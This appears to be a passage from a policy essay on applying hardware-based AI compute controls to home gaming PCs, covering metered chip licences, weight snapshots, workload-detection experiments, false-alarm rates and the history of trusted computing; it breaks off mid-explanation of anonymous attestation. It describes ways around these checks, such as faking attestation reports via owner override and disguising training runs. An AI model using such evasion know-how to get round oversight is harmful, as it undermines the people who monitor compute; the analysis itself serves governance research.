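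Whoever holds the private key decides what the machine will run. The chip can verify a signature but not the key holder's reasons for giving or withholding it, so the same key could block a messaging app as well as a training program, with no change to the hardware. On most PCs today, the owner can turn off the check or add their own keys, and a compulsory scheme would have to remove both options.

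### Licences that run out

A chip can also be designed to require a renewable licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. When the work is done, the chip shuts down or slows down until its operator gets a new licence. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include firmware-based licensing and four include a kill switch.

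Petrie designed the simplest version he could. His licence is a small file with three entries: the chip it is for, a licence number, and how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) it allows. The regulator signs the file. When the chip starts, it checks that the signature is genuine, the licence names this chip, the allowance makes sense, and the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number in protected memory and begins counting down the allowed cycles. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

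His design counts clock cycles because every AI chip can do so, and because he aimed to switch chips on or off rather than control what they do. He estimated that a trial version would take about three months to develop and a sturdier one about six. A firmware update could add the design to existing chips that already have signature checks, rollback protection and secure memory, as the H100 seems to. Designs with stronger protection in the hardware would take two to four years.

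Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. An RTX 5090 runs at about 2.4 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last nearly five days of continuous use. In Petrie's basic design, a chip loses whatever remains of its licence when it loses power. This suits data centres, where chips run day and night, but works badly for a PC that is switched off every night. A PC used for four hours of gaming a day would use about 3.5 percent of each licence and lose the rest. It would need 365 licences a year, compared with 13 if unused cycles carried over.

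The most secure way for a chip to record used licences is to burn tiny fuses that nobody can reset. Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare, so a graphics card could run out within its first year and never accept another licence. He suggests larger licences to save fuses, but these would also let a chip run longer after the regulator has decided to stop it. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a new request every time it starts. This needs no fuses, but an owner who had no internet for a summer would be without a working graphics card during that time.

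A PC with licences stored in advance would keep working offline until they ran out. Petrie also allows for chips that never connect to a network. The owner would send the regulator a list of device numbers, by email if necessary, and load the licences by hand. To prevent hoarding, the regulator could ask for attested proof that earlier licences have been used up.

The regulator would learn that the card exists and roughly how much its owner uses it. The application could also ask for the owner's name, location and purpose. Petrie thought the paperwork bearable because large companies own most AI chips, but they don't own most gaming cards. Aguirre and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also propose that chips report their location. The authorities probably already know a data centre's address, but a laptop's reports would amount to a record of where its owner goes.

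A regulator can't tell from a count of clock cycles whether a card is running a game or training a model. If the licences allow four hours of play a day, they also allow four hours of training a day, with progress saved each night and resumed the next evening. The owner could complete about a sixth of the training that the card could do by running all year. If training gets three times more efficient each year, the efficiency gains would make up for that loss in about 1.6 years. A limit tight enough to matter for longer would have to restrict ordinary play, or the regulator would have to find out what the card is running.

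The regulator holds a key that signs licences, and anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences. The manufacturer's key signs the firmware that enforces those licences, so anyone with that key could sign firmware that ignores them. Petrie suggests having several regulators and requiring all of them, or a fraction such as two-thirds, to sign each licence. He would rather manufacturers didn't decide who gets a licence, since they would have their own reputations to protect.

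It would also be harder to persuade individuals than companies to install the firmware. If the law can't compel installation, Petrie suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of approval for future chip purchases. A company that buys thousands of chips every year would comply, but the owner of an old card with an expired warranty loses nothing by refusing.

Petrie concedes that his firmware version is vulnerable to physical attack, but argues that this may need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats periodic authorisation as a supplement to export controls, meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and doesn't claim perfect security. Both positions are sensible as long as a dangerous project needs thousands of chips. If one gaming card were enough, a single owner with the right equipment could defeat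 the scheme.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed using regular signatures to make a global "soft pause" on industrial hardware possible, according to Coinlive's summary of *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025). Industrial AI machines would need the signatures to keep running, and withholding them would bring about the pause.

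A signature for that purpose doesn't have to be specific to one chip. If one published message unlocked every machine for a fixed period, the authorities would not need to know who owned what, and the gaming PC's owner could get the message from a friend's phone during the weeks offline. But the authorities could not stop one suspicious computer without stopping all of them. That makes some sense for an emergency pause on industrial machines, but on home computers, stopping one amateur's training run would also stop everyone else's games.

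### Limits on connections between chips

*How to not build AGI*, the enforcement chapter of Aguirre's essay, proposes giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to, with hardware that blocks all other connections. This would cap the size of a cluster without anyone monitoring what it does. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Five restrict the speed or delay of connections, and two limit how fast or how precisely a chip can calculate.

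Aguirre proposes starting with a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any AI model's output. He did not have households in mind, and an RTX 5090 would need about 400,000 years to reach the cap. But he concedes that as chips get faster, such a system would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps to individual GPUs.

The list works in a data centre because AI chips exchange data through dedicated high-speed links, and a manufacturer can build the restriction into those links. The RTX 5090 has no such link. It exchanges data with the rest of the PC through an ordinary expansion slot, which games also need, and the PC reaches other computers through the owner's broadband. A limit on pooled training would therefore have to apply to the internet connection.

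Such a limit would have to be extremely strict, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the owner joins a volunteer project to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to fit in the card's memory. At 40 percent of its rated speed, the card processes about 770 million tokens a day, or 1,500 batches of half a million tokens. If it exchanges results every 500 batches, as in DiLoCo, that makes three exchanges a day. At 4 bits per parameter, each message is 750 megabytes and takes less than two minutes to send at 60 megabits a second.

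The data traffic from this kind of training averages about 0.2 megabits a second over the day, less than a video call uses. A speed limit low enough to stop the training would also make the connection useless for most other purposes. The owner's internet provider would instead have to monitor where the data goes, which is surveillance of communications rather than a restriction on a chip.

A list of permitted connections stored on the graphics card would have almost no effect on a gaming PC over a year. The card would not report to anyone, and the list would work offline. Whoever signed the list would decide which machines could work together. A hobbyist training on a single card would not encounter the restriction. The design could still help stop someone from joining a few dozen gaming cards in a warehouse, if manufacturers could build the restriction into the expansion slot without breaking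 ordinary use.

### Stored snapshots of model weights

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a way for inspectors to find out afterwards what a chip did, since they can't watch every chip all the time. Firmware would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would have to keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.

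Inspectors later take a random sample of chips and read the stored snapshots of model weights. For each snapshot, the developer has to provide a training transcript that accounts for it. The two sides then use a secure procedure to check that training according to the transcript would have produced those weights. A snapshot without a matching transcript suggests a hidden run. The developer can hand over hashes instead of the weights and data, so the inspectors need not learn any trade secrets.

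A third part of the scheme tracks chips from the factory, to prevent a developer from hiding some of them. Shavit wanted the system to withstand cheating even by government hackers, though he calls it a high-level design that depends on solving several open technical problems.

Random sampling works well when a violation needs many chips. If a developer used 1,000 out of 10,000 chips for an illegal run, and each had saved a snapshot of it, an inspector who checked 50 chips at random would have a 99.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9^50) of finding at least one snapshot. But if one of 100 million gaming PCs were in violation, an inspector who checked a million would have a 1 percent chance of finding it.

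Snapshots would also capture different data on a gaming PC. An AI chip in a data centre mostly holds model weights, while a gaming card's memory holds scenery from games, open documents, family photographs and whatever else is on the screen. Saving all 32 gigabytes of memory once a day would produce nearly 12 terabytes a year. Saving only a hash each day would take about 12 kilobytes a year and would hide the photographs, but nobody can tell from a hash whether the memory held a photograph or part of a model. The firmware would have to recognise weights, or owners would have to explain every entry without detailed records of what they had done on their computers.

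Under this design, the gaming PC sends out no data for most of the year. The card keeps saving its hashes during the summer offline. The manufacturer holds the key that signs the logging firmware. If inspectors choose this PC, they need physical access to the card, so they must enter the house or have the owner bring the card in. The hobbyist must also have kept the training data and intermediate results from the autumn weekend. If the hobbyist deleted them to free disk space, inspectors could mistake this for an attempt to hide a model.

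Shavit restricts his proposed system to data-centre chips. He says that using hardware to enforce rules on smaller models would mean policing people's use of their own computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The system doesn't cover consumer GPUs or older chips without the security features, and he accepts that these gaps together limit how small a training run it can detect.

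### Plan A's two remedies for consumer chips

Plan A would leave consumer chips alone unless production was heading for about twice its current level. Astral Codex Ten describes two remedies in that case, which are cap-and-trade on consumer chips and redesigning them so that they can't train AI. The plan also allows combining the two by capping ordinary chips and leaving production of redesigned ones unlimited.

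In a cap-and-trade scheme the government sets a total and issues permits, and manufacturers buy and sell them. Astral Codex Ten compares the effect to a tax, because a buyer would pay more for a laptop but would not need a licence. It expects the scheme to hold consumer hardware briefly at roughly 2034 levels, until manufacturers have their redesigned chips ready. The permits would have to count computing power instead of devices, since otherwise manufacturers could put more power into each device.

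Under a cap on total production, a gaming PC would work as it does now. It would report nothing, work offline and contain no new keys, and its owner would notice the cap only when buying a replacement. Of all the designs, this one would affect individuals least. However, it is meant to stop someone from secretly gathering a large share of the world's devices, and it would not help if a single card were enough to be dangerous.

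Redesigned chips would also address that danger, if manufacturers could make them. The obvious objection is that graphics and AI rely on the same arithmetic. To draw a moving scene, a graphics card multiplies the coordinates of millions of points by matrices, small tables of numbers that describe the camera's position. A neural network multiplies much larger matrices, but a large matrix multiplication can be done as many small ones added together, so any programmable chip that does the small ones quickly can also do the large ones.

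Manufacturers could build gaming cards without the matrix units that recent ones contain. Games use those units to sharpen images but can run without them. But on the RTX 5090, the ordinary graphics units can still perform about 10^14 operations a second, half of what the card achieves with its matrix units. If training gets three times more efficient each year, halving the speed offsets about seven and a half months of that progress. Offsetting ten years would take a slowdown of 3^10, or about 59,000 times, and a card that did all its arithmetic that slowly could not run games.

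Restricting memory might work better, because training a model takes several times more memory than running it. This would also limit the detail in games, and owners might undo it. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops already upgrade the memory on gaming cards for AI work. A manufacturer could instead write firmware that detects training and slows it down, as Nvidia tried to do with cryptocurrency mining in 2021. This approach depends on how reliably a chip can distinguish training from other work, and it again gives the manufacturer control of the owner's card through its signing key.

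IAPS considers it very hard to draw a technical line between consumer and data-centre chips that designers couldn't get around, and it knew of no adequate proposal. It still recommends that manufacturers look for ways to make the two more distinct. Such a separation seems most plausible for phones and cheap laptops, which could have dedicated circuits for running trained AI models and little other computing power, and least plausible for gaming cards, the consumer devices best suited to training.

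A partial success might be enough for Plan A's purpose. If consumer chips became ten times worse at training, a covert project would need ten times as many and would be much harder to hide. But the same tenfold loss would gain only about two years for a state worried about a single card at home.

The table sets out what would happen if a state applied each design to a gaming PC.

| Design | What it detects or prevents | What it reveals about the owner | What manufacturers must do |
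|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Detects unapproved software since the last restart; misses training inside approved programs | Which machine it is, its system software, and when it is online | Fit a root of trust, including one on the graphics card, and certify its key |
| Signed code only | Prevents unapproved programs from running | Nothing directly; people who write software must apply for approval | Build in the public key, guard the private key, and block older versions |
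| Metered licence for each chip | Prevents use beyond the allowance; cannot tell games from training | That the card exists and how much it runs; possibly name, location and purpose | Add a usage meter, secure memory and a fixed device number |
| One signature for all chips | Stops every machine at once; cannot single out an offender | Nothing | Make chips halt without a current signature |
| Limits on connections | Prevents large local clusters; misses training on one card and slow pooling over the internet | Nothing, unless internet providers inspect traffic | Restrict connections through the ordinary expansion slot |
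| Snapshots of weights | Detects past training, but only on the cards that inspectors check | Training records and possibly other contents of memory; may require a home visit | Add logging firmware that the owner cannot alter, and track every card sold |
| Cap-and-trade | Limits the world's total consumer computing power; detects nothing | Nothing | Buy permits for the computing power they sell |
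| Chips that cannot train AI | Slows training on new devices; leaves existing cards as they are | Nothing, unless firmware reports on its use | Find a design that slows training far more than it slows graphics |

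## Experiments on telling AI training from other computation

Several of these designs would work only if there were a way to tell training from other computation. A licence would otherwise have to restrict games as well as training, and firmware would have to detect training before slowing it down. A state could find out what a computer is doing by reading everything on it, but experimenters have tried to detect training from much less data, mainly measurements of how hard a chip works and how much power it draws.

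Most experiments have studied an easier problem than enforcing a compute limit. Detecting that a computer is running AI at all is easiest, but this is nearly useless on a home computer, where games already use AI to sharpen images. Detecting training is harder, because training and using a model involve much of the same arithmetic. Detecting training above a limit is hardest, since people can spread the total over many months and machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also treats measuring the amount of computation and classifying its type as separate tasks with different technical requirements.

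### What a monitor can measure

Ordinary processors have performance counters, which count events such as fetches from slower memory. On Nvidia's graphics chips, software can read measurements such as power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use through a library called NVML. An inspector who doesn't trust the chip's own readings can measure its power draw with a probe clamped around its power cable. An internet provider can see the size and timing of a computer's messages even if the owner encrypts them. The code and data would be the most informative, but the inspector would also see whatever else the owner does on the computer.

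Training leaves a recognisable pattern because it repeats the same step thousands of times. Each step starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of data. In the backward pass, the chip works out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. The optimiser update then applies the adjustments. Inference needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update makes training stand out most. They expect the chip to spend much of the update waiting for memory and so to draw less power briefly.

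Other demanding programs load a graphics card in different patterns. A game's load changes with what is on the screen. Film rendering and scientific simulation can keep a card busy for days and often repeat a loop, but the loop has no backward pass or optimiser update.

A single reading is not enough to tell AI training from other computation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, measured how much arithmetic a chip did for each byte it moved from memory. Of the 286 non-training set-ups they tried, 101 fell within the range typical of training. For example, when a chatbot reads a long prompt, the chip does almost the same amount of arithmetic per byte as in training. Detectors therefore look at how the readings change over five seconds to a minute.

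### Experiments on graphics chips

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was an early public test using data from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It released records of 3,430 jobs, covering 26 types of neural network, that the researchers had run and labelled themselves. Their best program identified the type correctly 93 percent of the time from 60 seconds of readings from seven sensors. It was less accurate on the first minute of a job, perhaps because all jobs begin by loading data. The users were cooperative, and every job was training, so the test doesn't show whether a monitor could distinguish training from other computation.

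Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could tell AI training from other computation. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, including three consumer cards (an RTX 4050 in a laptop, an RTX 5080 and an RTX 5090). The runs covered training, inference, and other work such as simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier used nine NVML readings a second and had no access to the code or data. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, missed 1.1 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. In 421 of the 867 training runs, the experimenters tried to hide what they were doing.

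When Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier on a type of card left out of its training examples, accuracy was 100 percent for all three consumer models. A regulator might therefore not need recordings from every card on the market, but it would need recordings from a good variety, because classifiers trained on a single consumer model often scored below 50 percent on data-centre chips.

The study does not list games among its types of work, though games are the main reason people own these cards. A detector for home use would have to handle thousands of them. Until someone tests a detector on games, the 3.06 percent figure is only a rough guide to how often it would flag a gamer.

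NVML readings also pass through software that the owner controls. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering, signs them before sending, and verifies that the monitoring program is genuine. A home computer would need the root of trust and locked firmware described earlier before anyone could rely on its readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by measuring the current with a probe. They made 930 five-second recordings on one data-centre chip, an Nvidia H200, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. They also made 680 recordings while acting as adversarial users. A probe requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site, which a data centre can accommodate. In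 a home, an inspector would have to open the computer, attach the probe and make sure the owner did not tamper with it.

Both detectors learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that doesn't need such examples. The operator declares what the chip will run, the inspector records the chip's supply current during that work, and the monitor later raises an alarm if the current looks different. Kimpson tested this on one H200 with a small language model, acting as an adversarial user who hid training among declared work. The monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

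This method suits a data centre that does the same few jobs every day. A home user would have to declare every program and have somebody record it. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of the recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. A newly installed game on a home computer would probably set it off too.

Deliberate disguise generally lowers a detector's accuracy, especially when the disguise is new to it.

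### Mining detectors on ordinary PCs

For years, criminals have mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission. Antivirus companies therefore have to distinguish one kind of heavy computation from everything else people do on their machines. This is the closest existing parallel to detecting AI training on home computers.

In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues recorded processor counters on two laptops while they mined 11 cryptocurrencies and did 11 ordinary tasks, including a video call, 3D rendering, a molecular simulation and the game Team Fortress 2. They took 1,100 samples on each laptop. Their best classifier told mining from the ordinary tasks with at least 99.9 percent accuracy, and five seconds of readings were enough. They assumed that miners wouldn't disguise their work because doing so would reduce their profit,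 so in effect they tested only cooperative users. Recordings from one type of processor couldn't be used to detect mining on another.

The classifier was trained and tested on the same 11 ordinary tasks, which makes classification easier. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*, ran 962 harmless programs and 962 malicious ones, and found that their classifiers did worse on new programs than on those that had supplied the training examples. Even with the better methods, more than 20 percent of the flagged programs were harmless. That share would be much larger on an ordinary computer, where very little software is malicious, than in their sample, which was half malware. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale*, reported that many later studies had avoided the flaws they criticised.

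Zhou and colleagues also raised the more basic objection that malware is defined by its purpose, which counters don't measure. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, but the processor does the same work when people encrypt their own files. The only difference is who holds the key. Mining and training are easier to detect because each is a particular kind of calculation. But "dangerous training" is much more like malware, because the danger depends on what the model can do.

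Detection is possible on a very large scale. The Defender antivirus program that comes with Windows has included a cryptocurrency mining detector since 2021, and Microsoft says it is on by default on PCs with Intel Core processors from about 2015 or later. Intel counted over a billion processors able to run the underlying technology, according to AnandTech's *Microsoft and Intel Enable AI-Backed Protection Against CPU Cryptocoin Mining*. Microsoft's *Hardware-based threat defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) reported that Defender was finding one class of hidden miner on more than 200,000 devices a day.

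Microsoft says the detector reacts when certain counters pass a threshold, and a machine-learning model then checks whether the activity looks like mining. Defender combines the result with other evidence, such as one program inserting code into another. Microsoft's accounts give no error rates, so they don't show how many of the 200,000 detections were correct.

The parallel is also weaker than it looks from the numbers. Defender's detector monitors the main processor, whereas most AI training runs on the graphics card. It also works on behalf of the owner, who wants the miner removed because it uses their electricity. Someone training a model on their own card would have good reason to turn such a detector off. A false alarm from Defender blocks a program, which is much less serious than a visit from an inspector.

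According to the 2021 announcement of the mining detector, the same technology could recognise ransomware, and Microsoft's documentation dates a ransomware detector to 2022. Few people would object to that addition, but it shows that existing monitoring can be extended with little more than a new model and an update.

### Training above a limit

None of these experiments tested whether a monitor could tell that training had exceeded a limit. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in a single machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson used one chip. The recordings lasted hours at most.

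A single gaming card can't reach even the lowest of the MIRI draft's present thresholds in a year, so a monitor on one card could not show a breach. It would take about 400 cards running for a year to break the draft's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP. Each card's readings would look like those from a hobbyist's card that trained small models all year. To find a violation, the state would have to discover that the 400 cards were training the same model.

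Rahman and Tajdari discuss a similar problem with cloud companies, where a customer could divide a training run among several of them to stay below a reporting threshold. They cite an argument that the authorities could detect this, as long as each company reliably recognises training on its own chips. Home computers have no such company in between, so the state would have to collect reports from the machines themselves and match them, probably by looking at network traffic. As calculated earlier, a card in a pooled project might send less data than a video call. Shavit's stored snapshots could show that two cards held parts of the same model, but only if inspectors read the cards' memory.

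If algorithms improved so much that one graphics card could train a dangerous model alone, the state would no longer need to match reports from different machines. It would still need a running total of each card's training computation over months. Running time and clock speed give an upper bound on that total, but the bound would also be high for a keen gamer's card. The monitor would therefore have to classify every session correctly as training or other use, and record the result.

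*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become too alike for the distinction to remain a reliable boundary for regulation. This is already a problem with reasoning models, because most of the work in training them is generating attempts at problems, which is inference.

### False alarms among a billion computers

Suppose a state uses a detector to monitor one billion devices, and 1,000 of their owners are breaking the limit. The detector catches 99 percent of violators and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, far below Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06 percent.

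The detector catches 990 violators, but it also flags 0.1 percent of the 999,999,000 lawful devices, which is about a million. Only 990 of roughly 1,001,000 flags are right, or about one in a thousand. Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false flags when violators are this rare. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97 percent of their classifier's flags were correct, but well over half of their runs were training.

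The state could improve the odds that a device it examines belongs to a violator by examining only devices that run at high load almost continuously for, say, a month. Most people's computers never do this. The share of lawful devices that do is a guess, so the table gives results for one in a hundred and one in a thousand. It assumes that the examined group includes all 1,000 violators.

| Devices examined | Wrongly flagged | False alarms | Violators caught | Share of flags that are right |
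|---|---|---|---|---|
| All one billion | 0.1% | 1 million | 990 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All one billion | 3.06% | 31 million | 989 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Heavy users, 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 990 | 1 in 11 |
| Heavy users, 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 990 | 1 in 2 |
| Heavy users, 1 in 1,000 | 3.06% | 31,000 | 989 | 1 in 32 |

In the best case, half of the flags are correct, which is enough to justify a closer look. But people who use their cards heavily all month are mostly rendering films, mining, running simulations or training models legally. These are the uses a detector is most likely to misclassify, so the error rate would probably be higher in this group than among owners in general. Violators who trained for only part of each day would also fall outside the group, although their training would take longer.

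The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the detector identifies violations, whereas real detectors identify training. If one owner in a thousand trained small models as a hobby, that would add nearly a million flags on people who were training legally.

The 0.1 percent in the calculation above is the share of lawful owners who may have a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring, but the experiments mostly measured errors for each window of a few seconds. Someone who plays for four hours a day produces 480 windows of 30 seconds. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of windows, and the errors were independent, this person would trigger a false alarm about every second day. Real errors would cluster, so some games would cause alarms constantly and others never would. A monitor can also wait for several suspicious windows in a row before raising an alarm. Kimpson's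 monitor did this and still raised a false alarm within 8.8 hours.

If that period is a year, an experimenter could check the rate by running a detector on about 3,000 ordinary PCs for a year. If there were no false alarms, the true rate would probably be below 0.1 percent. This study wouldn't be especially expensive, and it would be more useful to this debate than a slight improvement in accuracy on a data-centre chip.

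A large state could investigate a million false alarms a year with about 1,500 inspectors, if each checked three homes every working day. At an error rate of 3.06 percent, it would need about 46,000. In either case, the inspections would burden the people visited more than the state, and nearly all of those people would be innocent.

### Whether a check can be narrow and private

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, David Schneider-Joseph (thedavidsj) claims that there is no known way to identify or prevent only the excessively risky uses of AI chips while preserving privacy and freedom for nearly all other uses. He spent many months looking for a technical solution and concluded that there probably isn't one. He also thinks that nothing in the history of computing provides a meaningful precedent. He describes himself as an expert on the computing that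 training and inference require, and says he played a leading role in advising the American government on chip export controls. He isn't against all regulation, and considers some export controls and customer identity checks justifiable.

Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving because it can determine whether a chip is training a model without access to the model, the data or the code. This is compatible with Schneider-Joseph's claim, which is about risky uses rather than training in general, most of which is harmless. Rahman and Tajdari's experiment shows that a monitor can detect training fairly well under test conditions, but not that it could pick out the training that a limit is meant to prevent.

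The readings also reveal more about a computer's user than they might seem to. Tang and colleagues used seven sensors to tell which of 26 types of network a chip was training. Gangwal and colleagues could tell which cryptocurrency a laptop was mining almost 99 percent of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals. A record precise enough to distinguish training from a game may well show which game someone was playing, and it would certainly show when someone was using the computer.

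Classifying the computation on the device and sending out only the verdict could reduce this problem. Most owners would not be flagged and would reveal very little. This is the most promising form of a narrow check, and Schneider-Joseph's unsuccessful search doesn't prove that it can't work. But an inspector couldn't tell from the verdict alone whether a flagged owner had broken the limit, and a second detector that used similar readings would probably be wrong about many of the same people. To clear themselves, flagged owners would have to show their code, their data and perhaps their other files. At the error rate assumed above, about a million innocent people would be in this position.

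## How device attestation has been used and opposed since 1999

A state would need remote attestation to show that owners of home computers hadn't replaced the detector before it could rely on the results. The computer industry has been building hardware for attestation since 1999, mainly to protect company data, films and music.

### The alliance and Palladium

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in October 1999. Business Wire's *Compaq, Hewlett Packard, IBM, Intel, and Microsoft Announce Open Alliance* (1999) gives the alliance's purpose as creating a common specification to make PCs more trustworthy for electronic commerce. Intel had recently angered the public by putting a serial number in its Pentium III processor. In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson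 wrote that he thought this reaction had led Intel to seek safety by acting with other companies. About 70 companies had joined by April 2000, and they had to sign non-disclosure agreements to learn more about the plans, according to The Register's *Intel, MS, other names face fresh privacy row* (2000).

By January 2001 the alliance had its first specification and IBM was fitting security chips to its NetVista desktops. *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2001) reported that large companies would probably be among the first buyers. In April 2003 many of the same firms set up a successor, the Trusted Computing Group. *Trusted Computing Group Forms* (Fisher, 2003) reported that the new group planned to adopt the existing specifications and had invited all 200 alliance members to join. The group still maintains the TPM standard.

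Microsoft had a more ambitious plan, called Palladium and later the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, described its four parts in *Trusted Computing* (2003). Memory curtaining would stop programs from reading each other's memory, and secure input and output would protect what people typed and saw from spying software. Sealed storage would encrypt a file so that only the program that had sealed it, on the same machine, could open it. Schoen thought all four parts could improve security, but he aimed his criticism almost entirely at the fourth, remote attestation.

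He also explained that, contrary to a common belief, Palladium would have let unapproved programs run, though other computers could have detected them and refused to cooperate. Even the plan that alarmed critics most would therefore have left an owner free to train a model. Microsoft meant to ship Palladium in 2004 but dropped most of it. The best-known part that survived is the disk encryption in Windows Vista.

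A bill sponsored by Senator Fritz Hollings would have made such technology compulsory in all consumer electronics. Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, wrote in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* that American proposals of the time, including the Hollings bill, would also have banned old computers from the internet. The bill failed, although large film companies supported it. A compute limit on home computers would need a similar law, with a stronger justification than preventing the copying of films.

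### The owner as adversary

Anderson argued that the technology would move control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software on it. Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe, had defended it on the grounds that society sometimes wants to constrain the user, for instance to stop people from winding back a car's odometer before selling it. Anderson replied that the technology then provides security for the seller and the software company, to the user's detriment.

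Needham's odometer is a fair comparison for a compute limit, because the limit would protect other people from the owner. Anderson's complaint about music companies is weaker against such a limit, but his warning about power is just as strong. He expected censorship to come in steps. A well-intentioned police force would get a court order to delete an illegal picture from every compliant PC, then a libel plaintiff would get one against a document, and eventually a dictator's secret police would erase everything a dissident had written.

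Stallman, who called the technology "treacherous computing", worried that programs would keep downloading new rules, so the rules could change after people had come to depend on it. Schoen argued that a website that accepts only approved software has to pay somebody to examine each new system, and has little reason to do so for a system few people use. He estimated that proving a new platform as safe as an old one might cost millions of dollars. A state that kept a list of approved operating systems would face the same problem, and users of unusual systems would probably wait longest for approval.

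Supporters replied that attestation was voluntary. In a set of draft principles, the Trusted Computing Group condemned coercing people into using it, but allowed coercion where it was "completely appropriate". The group's example was a bank that might go bankrupt unless it required attestation. Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, observed that most firms describe all their controversial decisions as necessary, and found the bank example odd because no bank required attestation.

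The critics were wrong about the timing. Anderson predicted that by 2008 the drawbacks of turning the technology off might be intolerable, but owners of ordinary PCs could ignore it for much longer. Stallman added a note in 2015 saying that the TPM had been "a total failure" for enforcing copy protection and that the TPMs then available were not dangerous. He reversed this judgement in 2022 because the newer TPM 2.0 supported attestation properly and Google was already using a similar check on phones.

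### Owner override

Schoen proposed "owner override" as a way to keep most of attestation's security benefits. He was already working on it in October 2002, when Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* outlined it. An owner physically at the computer could order the TPM to sign a report with register values the owner chose instead of the real ones. A virus couldn't give that order, so attestation would still prove that nobody had changed the software without the owner's knowledge. The owner could still change the software and keep the change private.

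Under the owner override that Schoen proposed in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, companies could still control their employees' computers, because the company would be the owner. Schoen admitted that game companies couldn't use attestation to stop cheating, and that the organisers of volunteer computing projects couldn't use it to catch participants who sent in false results. Schoen also reported that the industry resisted the idea.

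A compute limit could not allow owner override, because the owner is the person the state wants to check. Suppose the owner of the gaming PC described earlier starts an unapproved operating system, trains a model, and then tells the TPM to report the approved system. The signature is genuine, the random number is fresh and the register value is on the approved list, so the report passes every test. Attestation with an override could still help an owner discover that criminals were secretly training a model on the PC, but it could not show the state what the owner was doing.

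Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) distinguishes "lockdown" from "certainty". Under lockdown, the TPM comes with a preset list of signing keys and blocks any system not signed with one of them. Under certainty, owners choose the keys and the TPM reports whether their system matches. The hardware can be nearly identical in both cases, so a promise about the chip's purpose offers little protection unless the owner controls the keys.

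Because businesses wanted to enforce agreements with one another, Schoen also suggested weaker safeguards in 2004. One was to make each attestation slow to verify, so that a company could check a few partners but nobody could check the whole public. If verification took a minute on one processor, a state that wanted a daily report from a billion PCs would need about 700,000 processors running around the clock, which would be expensive for a large state but not impossible.

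Another suggestion was to let only registered parties verify a device's reports. This could suit a compute limit, because if the regulator alone could check the signatures, websites and software companies couldn't use the same mechanism to shut out rivals. But Schoen had not worked out how to build it, and it would not prevent abuse by the regulator.

### Anonymous attestation

If a TPM signed every report with the same key, anyone who received the reports could track that machine across the internet. The industry's first remedy was a "Privacy CA", a trusted company that checked each TPM and certified a separate key for it. But the company knew which key belonged to which machine, and could tell the verifier. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) points out that the company was also a single point of failure.

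Direct anonymous attestation removes the need to trust that company. It builds on a method for proving knowledge of a secret number x without revealing it. Everyone knows a number g and a kind of arithmetic in which raising g to a power is easy but working backwards to the power is infeasible. The TPM's public value is y = g^x. To sign a message, it works as follows:

1. It picks a random number r and calculates E = g^r.
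2. It gets c, a hash of the message and E.
3. It calculates s = r + c·x and releases E and s.

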